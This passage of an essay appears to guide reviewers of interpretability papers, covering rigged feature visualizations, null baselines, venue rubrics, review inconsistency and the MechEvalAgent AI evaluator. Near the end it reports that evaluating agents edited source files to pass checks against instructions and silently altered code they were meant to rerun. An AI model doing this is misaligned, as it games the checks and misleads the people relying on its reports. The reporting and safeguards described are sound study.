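Their first method adds a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. A rigged unit copies a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and one that responds to donuts when the input is a synthetic image being generated for a visualisation. A visualisation of the rigged unit therefore shows a donut, even though the unit responds to feathers in photographs. The researchers rigged the whole final layer of InceptionV1 this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a variant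 of the method, they could make the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

The second method needs no classifier. It works because synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added components that have no effect at ordinary activation levels but dominate at higher ones. Visualizing any of the 512 units in one layer of another network then produced nearly the same image, with no change in the network's accuracy.

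Few reviewers will encounter a rigged network, except perhaps when a company submits its own model for an audit. But the gap that the second method exploits also exists in ordinary networks, so Geirhos and colleagues tested an unaltered InceptionV1 as well. For a class such as "cat", they compared the activity that the synthetic image caused in each layer with the activity caused by real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

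This is good evidence that the synthetic image activates the "cat" unit by an unusual route. It is weaker evidence that such images are useless, because people in Borowski and colleagues' experiment did far better with them than by guessing. The paper also proves that a unit's maximum and minimum alone can't guarantee accurate predictions of its responses, since another network could share both and behave differently on all other inputs. This proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the images usually mislead.

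Olah and colleagues count feature visualization as causal evidence, since everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. That is true even of the rigged unit, which does respond to the synthetic donut, but the image doesn't show how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to explore rather than to confirm, and always showing them with real examples. A reviewer can reasonably ask for photographs from across the unit's activation range beside each synthetic image.

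### Maps under different settings

The maps that UMAP and similar algorithms draw depend mainly on how many neighbours of each dot the algorithm is set to keep close, how tightly it packs the dots and the random numbers it starts from. With too few neighbours, it can draw convincing clumps from pure noise.

A reviewer can ask for nine versions of the map, one for each combination of three neighbour settings and three random seeds, and check whether the same items stay together. The reviewer can ignore rotations, mirror images and the distances between far-apart clusters, which these algorithms preserve badly. If the paper's claim depends on a cluster of features about legal language, for example, the authors can mark its members on one map and show where they land on the other eight.

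The null baseline here is a map of shuffled data. The authors shuffle each column of numbers separately, which keeps the range of values in every dimension but destroys the relationships between dimensions. They then run the algorithm with the published settings. If the shuffled data produces equally neat islands, the islands in the paper are weak evidence of anything in the model.

The authors can also check a cluster numerically. For each feature in the cluster, they can list its ten nearest neighbours on the map and its ten nearest in the original space, and count the overlap. In a map of 4,096 features, two random lists of ten would share about 0.02 features on average. An overlap of four would be far better than chance, but six of the ten features closest on the map would still not be among the ten closest in the original space. For a claim about one cluster, this count is probably more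 useful than another dozen maps.

### Predicting an intervention

Once reviewers know the result of an intervention, they can easily find a story that fits it. They can avoid this by first predicting in writing which output should change, in which direction, and what should stay the same. Authors can help by putting the interventions and outcomes in separate files. If the outcomes are already in the paper, the reviewer can choose a few features from the random draw, send predictions to the area chair, and then ask the authors for the raw outputs.

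Predictions need a baseline too. If each prediction only says whether a score will go up or down, someone guessing at random will get at least eight out of ten right about 5.5% of the time. It is much harder to guess an answer as specific as "Sacramento", as in the experiment that swapped Texas for California.

The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested claims that particular attention heads carry out particular roles, using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple tasks with arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The paper separates four kinds of evidence:

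1. **Necessity.** Removing the head damages the task.
2. **Decodability.** Someone can read task information from the head's activity.
3. **Ablation reversal.** Putting the head's activity back into the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Moving the head's activity into a different prompt makes the model carry out the computation from the first prompt.

Many papers present the first three as proof of a head's role. One model did well on all three in the time-arithmetic task. Removing five selected heads cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 6.5, while the worst damage to any other kind of task was a factor of 1.6. Restoring the most important head's activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

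If that head carried the instruction "add", moving its activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The move raised the probability of the addition prompt's answer by a factor of about 3.4, which would look like a successful prediction without a control. But when Quirke took the activity from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, the corresponding probability rose by a factor of about 3.8. Since the effect was about as large without a change of computation, the head seems to have carried general context from one prompt to the other rather than a specific instruction to add.

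None of the heads Quirke examined passed all four tests. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and some of the results lack confidence intervals. The method detected transfer in some cases where it was known to exist, including one of three small models trained for the purpose, but Quirke acknowledges that it may still have missed transfer in the larger models' heads. The study is therefore stronger evidence that passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee passing the fourth than it is evidence that transferable instructions are absent. Reviewers can apply the design to other claims by asking what happens when the authors make an equally large change that should have no effect if their claim is correct.

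### The case for trusting what people see

All these tests replace an impression with a comparison, often a numerical one. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that the field should be more suspicious of numbers and more willing to treat qualitative results as central.

Interpretability is a young field, and researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. Most trained in mature fields, where people already know what to measure, and they may bring habits that don't fit interpretability.

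**A summary number leaves out most of the data.** Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small datasets with the same averages, spreads and correlation that look very different when plotted.

**In a young field, researchers may not know whether a metric measures the right thing.** They can measure it carefully, add error bars, and still learn nothing about the property it is supposed to represent. Olah and Jermyn describe how their own team tried "tanh regularization", a different way of penalising active features when training an autoencoder. The summary statistics looked very promising, but the team found they were misleading when it inspected the features.

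**Numbers are more useful for choosing between hypotheses than for coming up with them.** A nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy could not have tested nuclear fusion, because nobody had thought of it. Looking at rich data gives researchers a chance to notice something they hadn't thought to test.

**Some structure is too complex to be noise or an artifact.** Olah and Jermyn call this the "signal of structure". When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, he didn't need a significance test, because neither chance nor a flaw in the lens could have produced such an intricate pattern. This would have been true even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. One of their neural network examples is the set of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, which form an elaborate, regular pattern.

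**The structure must have no other source.** Olah and Jermyn apply this condition to saliency maps, which can look highly structured but mostly reflect the structure of the original photograph. They say the signal of structure can't provide confidence in such cases, so researchers need another argument or experiment. More generally, they warn that when a network is applied to a particular input, what the viewer sees could come from either the network or the input.

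### What the random-weight results do to the argument

The results on random models support the argument's criticism of metrics. The label score was popular and easy to automate, but it did not distinguish a trained model from a random one. Chanin likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two metrics in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders, are too unreliable to use at their usual settings. Heap and colleagues based their entropy measure on a suspicion about what the features were like, which is how Olah and Jermyn think good metrics should develop.

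The same results make the signal of structure a less reliable guide for reviewers. A dashboard on which every passage contains "trainers" is far too regular to be noise, so it would pass inspection by eye, but it came from a model that had learned nothing. Olah and Jermyn's definition excludes this case because the regularity comes from the text, but the viewer can't see that. Even when a pattern is too complex to be chance, reviewers need a baseline to rule out the input as its source.

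Their curve-detector example is stronger evidence that the pattern comes from the model. It shows only the model's weights, with no photograph or text involved, so the pattern has fewer possible sources. Researchers can also plot the same weights before training, which takes almost no extra work.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have replied that the problem is the metric, not the method. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion from early 2025, one participant was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real models. Another pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to label automatically, which would explain the high scores. That explanation fits Heap and colleagues' entropy results well.

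Participants also noted that Bricken and colleagues had run this baseline in 2023. Their random-weight model had many single-token features, such as "span" and "nature", and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical text. They couldn't find sensible interpretations for the second group, and published the features so that readers could check. Displays ought to handle null baselines this way, but the people who judged the features had also built the method and apparently knew which model was random. A blind comparison by outsiders would be more convincing.

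Heap and colleagues now largely agree with the defenders. An early version of their paper suggested that autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned. The later version describes the result as a limitation of the evaluation and says it doesn't imply that autoencoders fail to find meaningful features in trained models. Korznikov and colleagues also call their findings a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on autoencoders. Both seem right, but a high average label score, which used to count in favour of a set of features, is now very weak evidence without a baseline.

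### What needs a baseline

A reviewer can accept existence claims and counterexamples from a visualization alone, and can also accept that a hypothesis is worth publishing if the paper labels it as a hypothesis. Elaborate structure in the weights themselves also deserves a good deal of trust, especially if the paper shows the untrained weights for comparison.

A claim that the pattern reflects something the model learned, or how it computes, needs a comparison suited to the display:

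| What the reader sees | Where else it could come from | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map over a photograph | Outlines in the photograph | The same map from a random-weight model, on images with a prominent object that the model should ignore |
| Feature dashboard | Repeated words in the text | Features from a random-weight model, judged blind, with single-token features counted separately |
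| Synthetic image | The procedure that drew it | Photographs from across the unit's range |
| Cluster on a two-dimensional map | The layout settings | Other seeds and settings, a map of shuffled data, and neighbour counts |
| Changed output after an intervention | Any disturbance of that size | A matched change that should have no specific effect |

If the authors can't run the baseline in time, they can often keep the result and weaken the claim. Instead of "The model has learned a concept of legal language", which needs the baseline as support, they could write "We found a feature that responds to legal language", which can be true even if the feature only reflects the words in the text.

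## Scoring the paper with a venue's rubric

After sampling the display and asking for baselines, a reviewer fills in the venue's form. Some forms have eleven scores and others have two yes-or-no questions. The form affects how much a missing random draw counts against a paper and how much an attractive display can make up for it.

### What the forms ask

*Distill*, the journal that published the activation atlas article, designed its *Reviewer Worksheet* with interactive articles in mind. The worksheet has eleven scores, each from 1 to 5. One is for the significance of the contribution. Five are for communication: structure, writing, the style of diagrams and interfaces, their impact on how readers think, and readability. The last five are for scientific integrity: support for the claims, evaluation of limitations, ease of replicating or falsifying the results, citation of relevant work,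 and overall intellectual honesty. *Distill* is on indefinite hiatus and no longer accepts submissions, so the worksheet is now mainly useful as a model for other venues.

Interactive diagrams can raise scores in both halves of the worksheet. Distill lists them, along with notebooks and open-source code, as ways to make results easier to replicate or falsify. This is reasonable when readers can open any feature, but not when the diagram contains only hand-picked ones.

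Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, accurate and convincing evidence must support a paper's claims, and the paper must clearly communicate findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. Reviewers can't reject a paper for lacking novelty or impact. If the claims go beyond the evidence, the authors can run more experiments or narrow the claims. Under the *guidelines for reviewers*, each reviewer answers yes or no on each of the two criteria instead of giving a numerical score, explains the answers, and lists the changes needed, marking which ones are critical.

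Those guidelines still use an older wording of the first question, which also calls for "clear" evidence. The newer criteria move clarity to the second question. This is an improvement for papers with displays, because reviewers can judge the quality of the evidence separately from its presentation.

JoVI asks whether the evidence supports the claims and whether they generalise beyond a narrow case. It then separates three kinds of validity:

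- **Construct validity:** the evidence measures the thing that the paper makes a claim about.
- **External validity:** there is evidence for any generalisation beyond the study.
- **Analytical validity:** the calculations suit the research question, and the authors report them accurately.

JoVI also discourages reviewers from relying on arbitrary cutoffs. A reviewer who writes "twelve examples are too few" has to explain why. In most papers of this kind, the reason would be that the authors chose the examples themselves, which would still be a problem if there were fifty.

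The large conferences use similar forms. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) has reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and the paper overall from 1 to 6, and rate their own confidence. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) list support for the claims under quality, along with the choice of methods, completeness and honesty about weaknesses. ICML's *2026 Reviewer Instructions* (2026) give central claims more prominence in the equivalent score, called soundness, and require reviewers to justify a 1 or 2. ICLR's *2026 Reviewer Guide* (2026) includes support for the claims among four key questions for deciding whether to recommend acceptance.

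### Guidelines, grades and a checklist for interpretability

All of these forms leave it to the reviewer to know what good evidence about a feature looks like. Lan and colleagues propose more specific guidelines, as part of a plan for a platform on which researchers would keep reviewing work after publication. Their tables pair common pitfalls with ways to check for them. Six are especially relevant to displays:

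| Pitfall | Check |
|---|---|
| The explanation fails on a wider range of inputs | Test it on altered inputs and held-out data |
| The authors picked favourable examples | Use random or complete slices and report failures |
| There are no sanity checks | Run the method on null baselines and confirm that the results get worse |
| There is no causal evidence | Remove or replace the component and measure the effect |
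| The feature misses some cases of its concept | Measure recall, and use interventions to look for absorption |
| The features depend on the training run | Train several autoencoders from different random seeds and see which features recur |

The last check usefully adds to the baselines in the previous section. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points can learn different features, so some features in a display may be specific to one training run.

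Lan and colleagues also list red flags. One is a purely qualitative visual with no attempt to falsify it, which is fair. Another is relying mainly on people's subjective scores, which they would replace with preregistered automated tests. This advice needs care, because they also warn against relying too much on automatic labels. For a feature dashboard, a blind comparison with baseline features would probably work better.

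Their grades are for a narrower purpose, judging whether a circuit is minimal. A circuit C is minimal if removing any component k makes it match the model M less well:

F(M, C without k) > F(M, C) for every k in C

Here F measures the mismatch between circuit and model. In Lan and colleagues' example, software would estimate a degree of minimality between 0 and 1 from the damage each removal does, then convert it to a grade from A to E, using cutoffs from 0.95 down to 0.60. The example illustrates how software could combine evidence, and they don't present it as a finished scale. Even an A wouldn't show whether the labels on the circuit's parts were correct.

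The checklist for circuit explanations is closer to something a reviewer could use now. After confirming that the paper claims a small circuit, it covers evidence that the circuit:

- is sufficient for the task;
- is necessary for the task;
- really is small;
- works on held-out data;
- isn't a cherry-picked case;
- has support from interventions;
- passes sanity checks against null baselines;
- stays the same across random seeds;
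- doesn't depend on how the pruning procedure breaks ties.

The last item matters because pruning often removes components one at a time, starting with the least important. If two components are equally unimportant, the choice of which to remove first can change the final circuit.

Lan and colleagues used a language model to apply the checklist to a toy explanation of how a model identifies the recipient in a sentence. The explanation passed every item except the last two. The tool checks only the written explanation, so it can find a missing test more easily than a bad one. Authors who report a null baseline could pass that item even if they ran the baseline incorrectly.

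### An invented submission on five scales

The following submission is invented, and so are its results and scores.

The authors train a sparse autoencoder on an open-weight language model and build a display of its 10,000 features. The display is fast and attractive, with a linked map, search box and dashboards. The PDF shows 12 hand-picked examples and no random sample. In one intervention, the authors turn up a feature labelled "contract law", and 18 of 20 answers on unrelated topics acquire contract language, compared with 1 of 20 for a random direction of the same size. The supplement contains the code and a frozen copy of the display. In the abstract, the authors state that most of the features are interpretable and that the model uses them to write its answers.

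The intervention is good evidence that one feature can change the model's answers. But there is hardly any evidence about the other 9,999, beyond the authors' reading of examples they chose. A reasonable reviewer might score the paper like this:

| Form | Result | Where the missing evidence counts | Where good design could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill | 39 points out of 55 | Support for claims, limitations and honesty, each 2 out of 5 | Interface style and impact, each 5 out of 5 |
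| TMLR | "No" on evidence, "yes" on interest | The first question | Only by making the findings easier to understand |
| JoVI | Major revision | External and construct validity | Presenting the display as a useful tool |
| NeurIPS | Quality 2, clarity 4, significance 3, originality 3; overall 3 or 4 | Quality | Clarity, and perhaps significance and originality |
| Lan and colleagues' six checks | One partial pass, five failures | Every check except causal evidence | Nowhere directly |

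The Distill total also includes 3 for significance and 4 for each of the remaining five scores. The worksheet has no rule for adding the scores up, and a careful editor wouldn't accept a paper with a 2 for support just because the diagrams were excellent. But adding them up would give a lot of credit for design. Suppose the authors replaced the display with a plain list and lost three points on each of the two diagram scores, bringing the total down to 33. If they then drew 30 features at random, reported six failures and adjusted the abstract, the three scores of 2 might each rise to 4. The total would then be 39 again, the same as for the polished display without a random draw.

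TMLR's form suits this submission best. The reviewer can answer "no" to the first question and request one critical change, either a random draw with a count of failures or an abstract limited to the 12 features and the one intervention. The second option takes almost no work and still leaves a respectable paper. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* include new approaches to visualisation in the journal's scope, and the journal accepts work of modest significance if it meets both criteria.

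A JoVI reviewer would also question whether the intervention supports the abstract's claim that the model uses the feature in ordinary writing. Turning the feature up shows only that it can affect answers. Turning it down while the model writes a contract would test the claim more directly. Alternatively, the paper could drop its claims about the model and present the display as a tool, since JoVI counts systems that let people do new things as a contribution. It would then need evidence that people can do something useful with the display. Showing that the search box is fast wouldn't be enough, because JoVI warns against inferring benefits to people from computational performance.

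The overall score at NeurIPS is the hardest to predict. The definitions of both 3 (borderline reject) and 4 (borderline accept) describe a technically solid paper and give limited evaluation as an example of a reason to reject. They differ in whether the reasons to accept outweigh the reasons to reject. A stricter reviewer could call the evaluation "weak" instead of "limited" and give a 2. Submitting under "Concept & Feasibility", a category for ideas too large to validate in one paper, would not avoid the problem, because NeurIPS still requires strong support for the claims in those papers.

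The text of the review may therefore be more useful than its scores. NeurIPS encourages reviewers to state what would change their scores. For this paper, a reviewer could write: "Please draw 30 features at random and report how many have a describable pattern. If at least 24 do, I will raise quality from 2 to 3." The cutoff is 24 because six failures in 30 would still support "most". NeurIPS authors can include such results in their response, although the decision is still based on the original submission. ICLR lets reviewers request limited experiments that help validate existing results, and a random draw from a finished display would be a very small one.

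### When two committees score the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who happens to review the paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They divided reviewers into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version from 2021. They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions, assigned each of these papers twice the usual number of reviewers and split the reviewers at random between the two copies. The 2021 committees didn't know about the experiment.

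| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.58 before discussion, 0.59 after |

The third row shows the share of papers, 2*p*(1 − *p*), on which two committees would disagree if each accepted papers at random at the same rate *p* as the real committees. The real committees disagreed less often than this, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the process. The 2021 figures also slightly understate the disagreement, because they count as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

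Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i* as

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where fᵢ is the part that a paper's reviewers share, bⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and εᵢⱼ is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

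This may understate the problem. If individual opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers' scores should produce a correlation between committees of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so that some of what looks like shared judgement is particular to that committee.

Two committees can disagree without either being wrong, since many papers are borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of the 203 papers with conflicting decisions to look at the other committee's reviews, and got feedback on 99. The chair said that the paper could have gone either way in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%.

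The most important disagreements for interpretability are those where one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. Reviewers can easily miss the absence of a random draw because nothing in the PDF looks wrong, so acceptance alone is weak evidence that anyone noticed it.

These experiments provide limited evidence about displays because they covered machine-learning papers in general, and the reported correlations are for overall scores, not for narrower ones such as support for claims. In 2021, some authors also put more effort into answering the reviews that seemed more favourable. For 50 papers, they responded only on the copy with the higher average score, which may have affected the comparison. Later repeats of the two-committee design are hard to find. NeurIPS's *2026 AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment* (2026) addresses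 a different question by randomising whether reviewers can use a language model.

Even if a new rubric made reviewers more consistent, somebody would still have to check whether it made them more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They could also agree by accepting the papers with the most impressive displays.

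### Do these papers need their own rubric?

The main argument for a dedicated rubric is that a general reviewer may not know what to look for. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. In the example, researchers report that certain components raise the probability of the answer "urgent". The auditors reproduce the result and find nothing wrong with the prompts or baselines. But when they measure the gap between the model's scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components have almost no effect or the opposite effect.

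This can happen because a component may raise the probability of "urgent" by making some third answer less likely. A specialist would probably think to check for this, but someone who only has to say on a form whether the claims are "well supported" might not.

With a rubric, authors would also know what to prepare. Drawing 30 features takes an hour before submission but can be awkward to fit into a short response period. Other fields have similar standards. Lan and colleagues cite one from biology that specifies the minimum information authors must report about experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer criteria for the different aspects of a paper but warn against trying to remove subjective judgement altogether.

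Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor", and they want guidelines to be one consideration among several. Their sample scorecard shows why. Even with eight passes out of ten, the two failures leave open the possibility that the circuit is only one of several that would fit equally well. Authors could also pass a "random draw" item by sampling 30 features from a list they had already filtered for clarity.

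Rubrics can also become outdated. A rubric from a few years ago might well have required a high automatic label score, which now looks like weak evidence because random models can get one too. Venues would then have rewarded weak evidence, and authors would have optimised for it. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general approaches such as activation patching will outlast particular tools. Their reply seems right for broad principles like using a null baseline, but less so for numerical thresholds.

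New questions may not produce consistent answers either. In the 2021 experiment, the two sets of committees flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Reviewers have to use judgement to decide whether a paper raises an ethical concern. The same is true of deciding whether its authors have disclosed their assumptions, and Lin and Liu's coders often disagreed about that. Questions with factual answers, such as how many features the authors tested, should be easier to answer consistently, though nobody seems to have tried this with interpretability papers.

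The objections apply more strongly to a separate set of scores than to a few extra questions. A score for "interpretability rigour" would probably be as noisy as the existing scores, and an area chair might average it with them. A factual question adds information without scoring the paper's quality, and a reviewer can still decide that a chosen example is all the paper needs.

### Questions that an existing form could absorb

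In 2025, ICML asked reviewers similar questions, such as which claims lacked clear and convincing evidence and which experimental designs they had checked. A venue could add the first four questions below to its author checklist and the fifth to its review form. "None" should be an acceptable answer if the abstract is consistent with it, just as "no" is usually acceptable on the NeurIPS checklist. The right-hand column gives the answers for the invented submission.

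| Question | Answer for the invented paper |
|---|---|
| Which claims in the abstract depend on the display? | Most features are interpretable, and the model uses them |
| How many items does the full set contain, how did the authors choose the ones in the paper, and how many failed in a random draw? | 10,000; the authors picked 12 by hand; no random draw |
| What did the same method produce where there was nothing to find? | Not tested for the features; 1 of 20 answers changed in the intervention's control |
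| For how many features did the authors test an effect on the model, and how did they choose them? | One, chosen by the authors |
| Which items in the display did the reviewer open, apart from the authors' examples? | None |

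## Reviewer time and the use of AI agents to run the checks

Even five extra questions add to reviewers' work, and conferences already struggle to find enough reviewers. NeurIPS submissions rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, an increase that Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, cite as a reason to have AI agents evaluate research. Most of the increase came after 2020, when the total was 9,467 according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

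The growth seems to have continued in 2026. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 main-track papers at that year's conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,290, about a quarter of submissions (NeurIPS, 2025). At the same acceptance rate, the 2026 conference would have had roughly 32,000 submissions.

Other venues are in a similar position. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 involved more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. In a Mastodon post, Hiemstra (2026) puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 and shares a screenshot of a claim that the conference received more than in all its earlier years combined. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for computational linguistics conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in its May 2026 round, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record (*ACL sustainable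 reviewing policy*, 2026). *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) reports that TMLR now gets 500 submissions every 19 days, up from 500 every 60 days or so, which would be a rise from about 3,000 to 9,600 a year.

NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025. If every paper needs three or four reviews, each reviewer has three or four papers on average. The same calculation for ICML 2026 gives four to six. These averages ignore papers that the chairs reject before review, which would lower the load, and reviewers who never deliver, who would raise it for the others. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people for 2026 and received nearly 29,000 submissions.

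Some venues have started to ration reviews. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has capped the number of papers it reviews. Each submission has to come with a qualified person who will review or chair, and submissions without one enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. TMLR has announced quotas on submissions per author. Both rules should protect the time reviewers have for each paper, but neither ensures that they know about sparse autoencoders.

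### Three hours or ten

Reviewing five papers takes 15 hours at three hours each, and 50 hours, more than a working week, at ten hours each. Three hours is probably closer to what a conference can expect, and ten might be realistic for a journal. The table shows one way to divide three or ten hours when reviewing a paper with an interactive display.

| Task | Three-hour review | Ten-hour review |
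|---|---|---|
| Read the paper and list its claims | 60 min | 120 min |
| Check that the display opens and matches the paper | 5 min | 10 min |
| Judge a random draw of features | 30 min (15 features) | 50 min (30 features) |
| Judge 30 baseline features, mixed in blind | – | 45 min |
| Test the most important label on new text | 10 min | 40 min |
| Read raw outputs from the main intervention | 15 min | 60 min |
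| Read the code that selects and filters examples | – | 60 min |
| Rerun one result | – | 90 min |
| Write the review | 40 min | 75 min |
| Read the other reviews and the authors' response | 20 min | 50 min |

A draw of 15 features is small but useful. If none fails, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that at most 18% of the displayed features fail. If three reviewers pool their draws and find no failures among 45 features, the bound falls to 6.4%.

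Reviewers who are short of time can first skip the showcase examples, because the PDF already contains the best of them. Next, they can leave out comments on colours, wording and the layout of the map, unless a claim depends on the map. They should also drop rerunning the code early, even though it seems like the most rigorous check. Bai and colleagues had people who know the field work through a fixed set of checks on interpretability research, which included reproducing the results. These people took 2.2 hours per project on average, but often more than 3.35 hours for repositories written by people, which is longer than the whole of the shorter review.

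Reviewers who are short of time should drop the random draw and the raw outputs last, since these are the quickest way to find out that an abstract is wrong. But if a paper claims only that a mechanism exists in one case, the half hour for the draw is better spent on the intervention.

Reviewers should also say what they did not check. A sentence such as "I sampled 15 features but did not run the code" lets the area chair ask someone else to run it. A conference as large as ICML may have nobody else to ask, though, because rerunning the code of 24,000 papers at 3.35 hours each would take about 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

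### How MechEvalAgent works

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer, for example by opening files and running programs. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent out of several such agents, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It does roughly what a very patient reviewer would do with a mechanistic interpretability paper and its repository:

1. It takes in a written part and a part that runs. The written part is a plan, with the goal, hypothesis and intended method, and a report of the results. The other part is the code, the data and a walkthrough that explains them. Papers by people rarely come with a plan, so for these the researchers extracted the goal, claims and method from the paper.
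2. The first group of checks covers coherence. Agents look at whether the code does what the plan describes, whether the conclusions follow from the results, and whether the effects are large and statistically sound enough to support them. If an AI agent did the research, they also check whether it followed its instructions.
3. The second group covers reproducibility. The system tests whether the code runs and computes what it is supposed to compute, then repeats the experiments without access to the report. A separate agent compares the new results with the originals and looks for signs that the replication made something up.
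4. The third group covers generalisability. An agent tries to apply the findings to another model, to new data or to a related task.
5. For each item on a checklist, the answer is pass or fail. Bai and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times and counted an item as a pass only if it passed every time.

Using separate agents serves the same purpose as covering a feature's label before reading the passages. An agent that already knew the reported answer might reproduce it from the report instead of the code. The plan is useful because it shows when researchers quietly replaced their intended method with one that gave a nicer result, which a finished paper usually doesn't show.

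The checklist makes results easy to add up and to compare with human judgements, but it may also limit how many issues the system identifies. Bai and colleagues found anecdotally that MechEvalAgent identifies even more without one.

### Thirty research outputs

Bai and colleagues tried the system on 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent replicated a published result. In another ten, an AI agent investigated an open question, such as which circuits relate to sarcasm. The other ten were repositories that people had written for their own papers. Three human experts then evaluated the projects with the same checklist and instructions.

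The experts found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them (77%). It also reported 51 failures that the experts had not listed, mostly about reproducibility and generalisability, which take people the longest to check. Agreement between the system and the experts was above 80% in each of the three groups. MechEvalAgent took under 30 minutes for most of the AI-made projects and around an hour for the human-written ones.

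MechEvalAgent caught some problems that would matter a great deal to a reviewer. In one project, removing the circuit that supposedly explained a behaviour had only 0.73 times as much effect as removing random components. The project's own results included this null baseline, which contradicted its claim, but the human expert had noted only that the justification was insufficient. In another, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the model's. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. The replicated figure was better, but a reader of the report could not have seen the unexplained selection, and the expert had found nothing wrong. A third project concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose performance was −4.2% of the full model's, which means that the circuit on its own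 slightly favoured the wrong answer.

The human-written repositories had problems too. One, for a method of erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two sets of experiments in the paper. Another contained a notebook file that would not open. An artifact committee's quick test can catch problems like these.

Together, the experts and the system found 138 failures, 67 of which were found by both. If all 138 were real and the two searches were independent, the estimated total would be about 87 × 118 / 67, or 153, so both would have missed around 15. But they worked from the same checklist and probably both found the obvious failures, so the number missed is likely higher.

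However, some of the 51 extra failures may not be things that people missed. Much of the disagreement about reproducibility came from an item on redundant code, where the system and the experts differed over the rule. The system counted repeated blocks as redundant and the experts did not. The three-run rule also makes failures more likely. If a single run wrongly fails an item 5% of the time, at least one of three independent runs will do so about 14% of the time. The experts rated the quality of the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that they accepted most of what it reported, but all three co-wrote the paper and so were rating their own tool. Only one expert examined each project, so there is no way to tell how often two experts would have agreed.

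The 80% agreement also needs careful interpretation, because two evaluators who pass most items will often agree by chance. If each passed 80% of the items at random, they would agree on 68%. Bai and colleagues' comparison with weaker versions of the system is more informative. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator saw only the final report, or saw the code but could not run it. This is good evidence that running the code matters, although part of the drop was to be expected, because many items ask whether something runs or replicates, and evaluators that couldn't try tended to answer "fail".

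For someone reviewing research done by people, the main limitation is that AI agents made two-thirds of the projects. Those projects came in the format the system expects, and they may contain different mistakes from the ones people make. Only ten repositories were written by people, which is too few to say much about the typical conference submission.

In early runs, the evaluating agents also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade it. At other times they silently altered code they were supposed to copy and rerun. Stricter prompts nearly solved this, and the researchers restricted file access and tracked every change. Anyone who uses such a system should give it a read-only copy and compare checksums afterwards.

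### AI reviewers and 45 scientists

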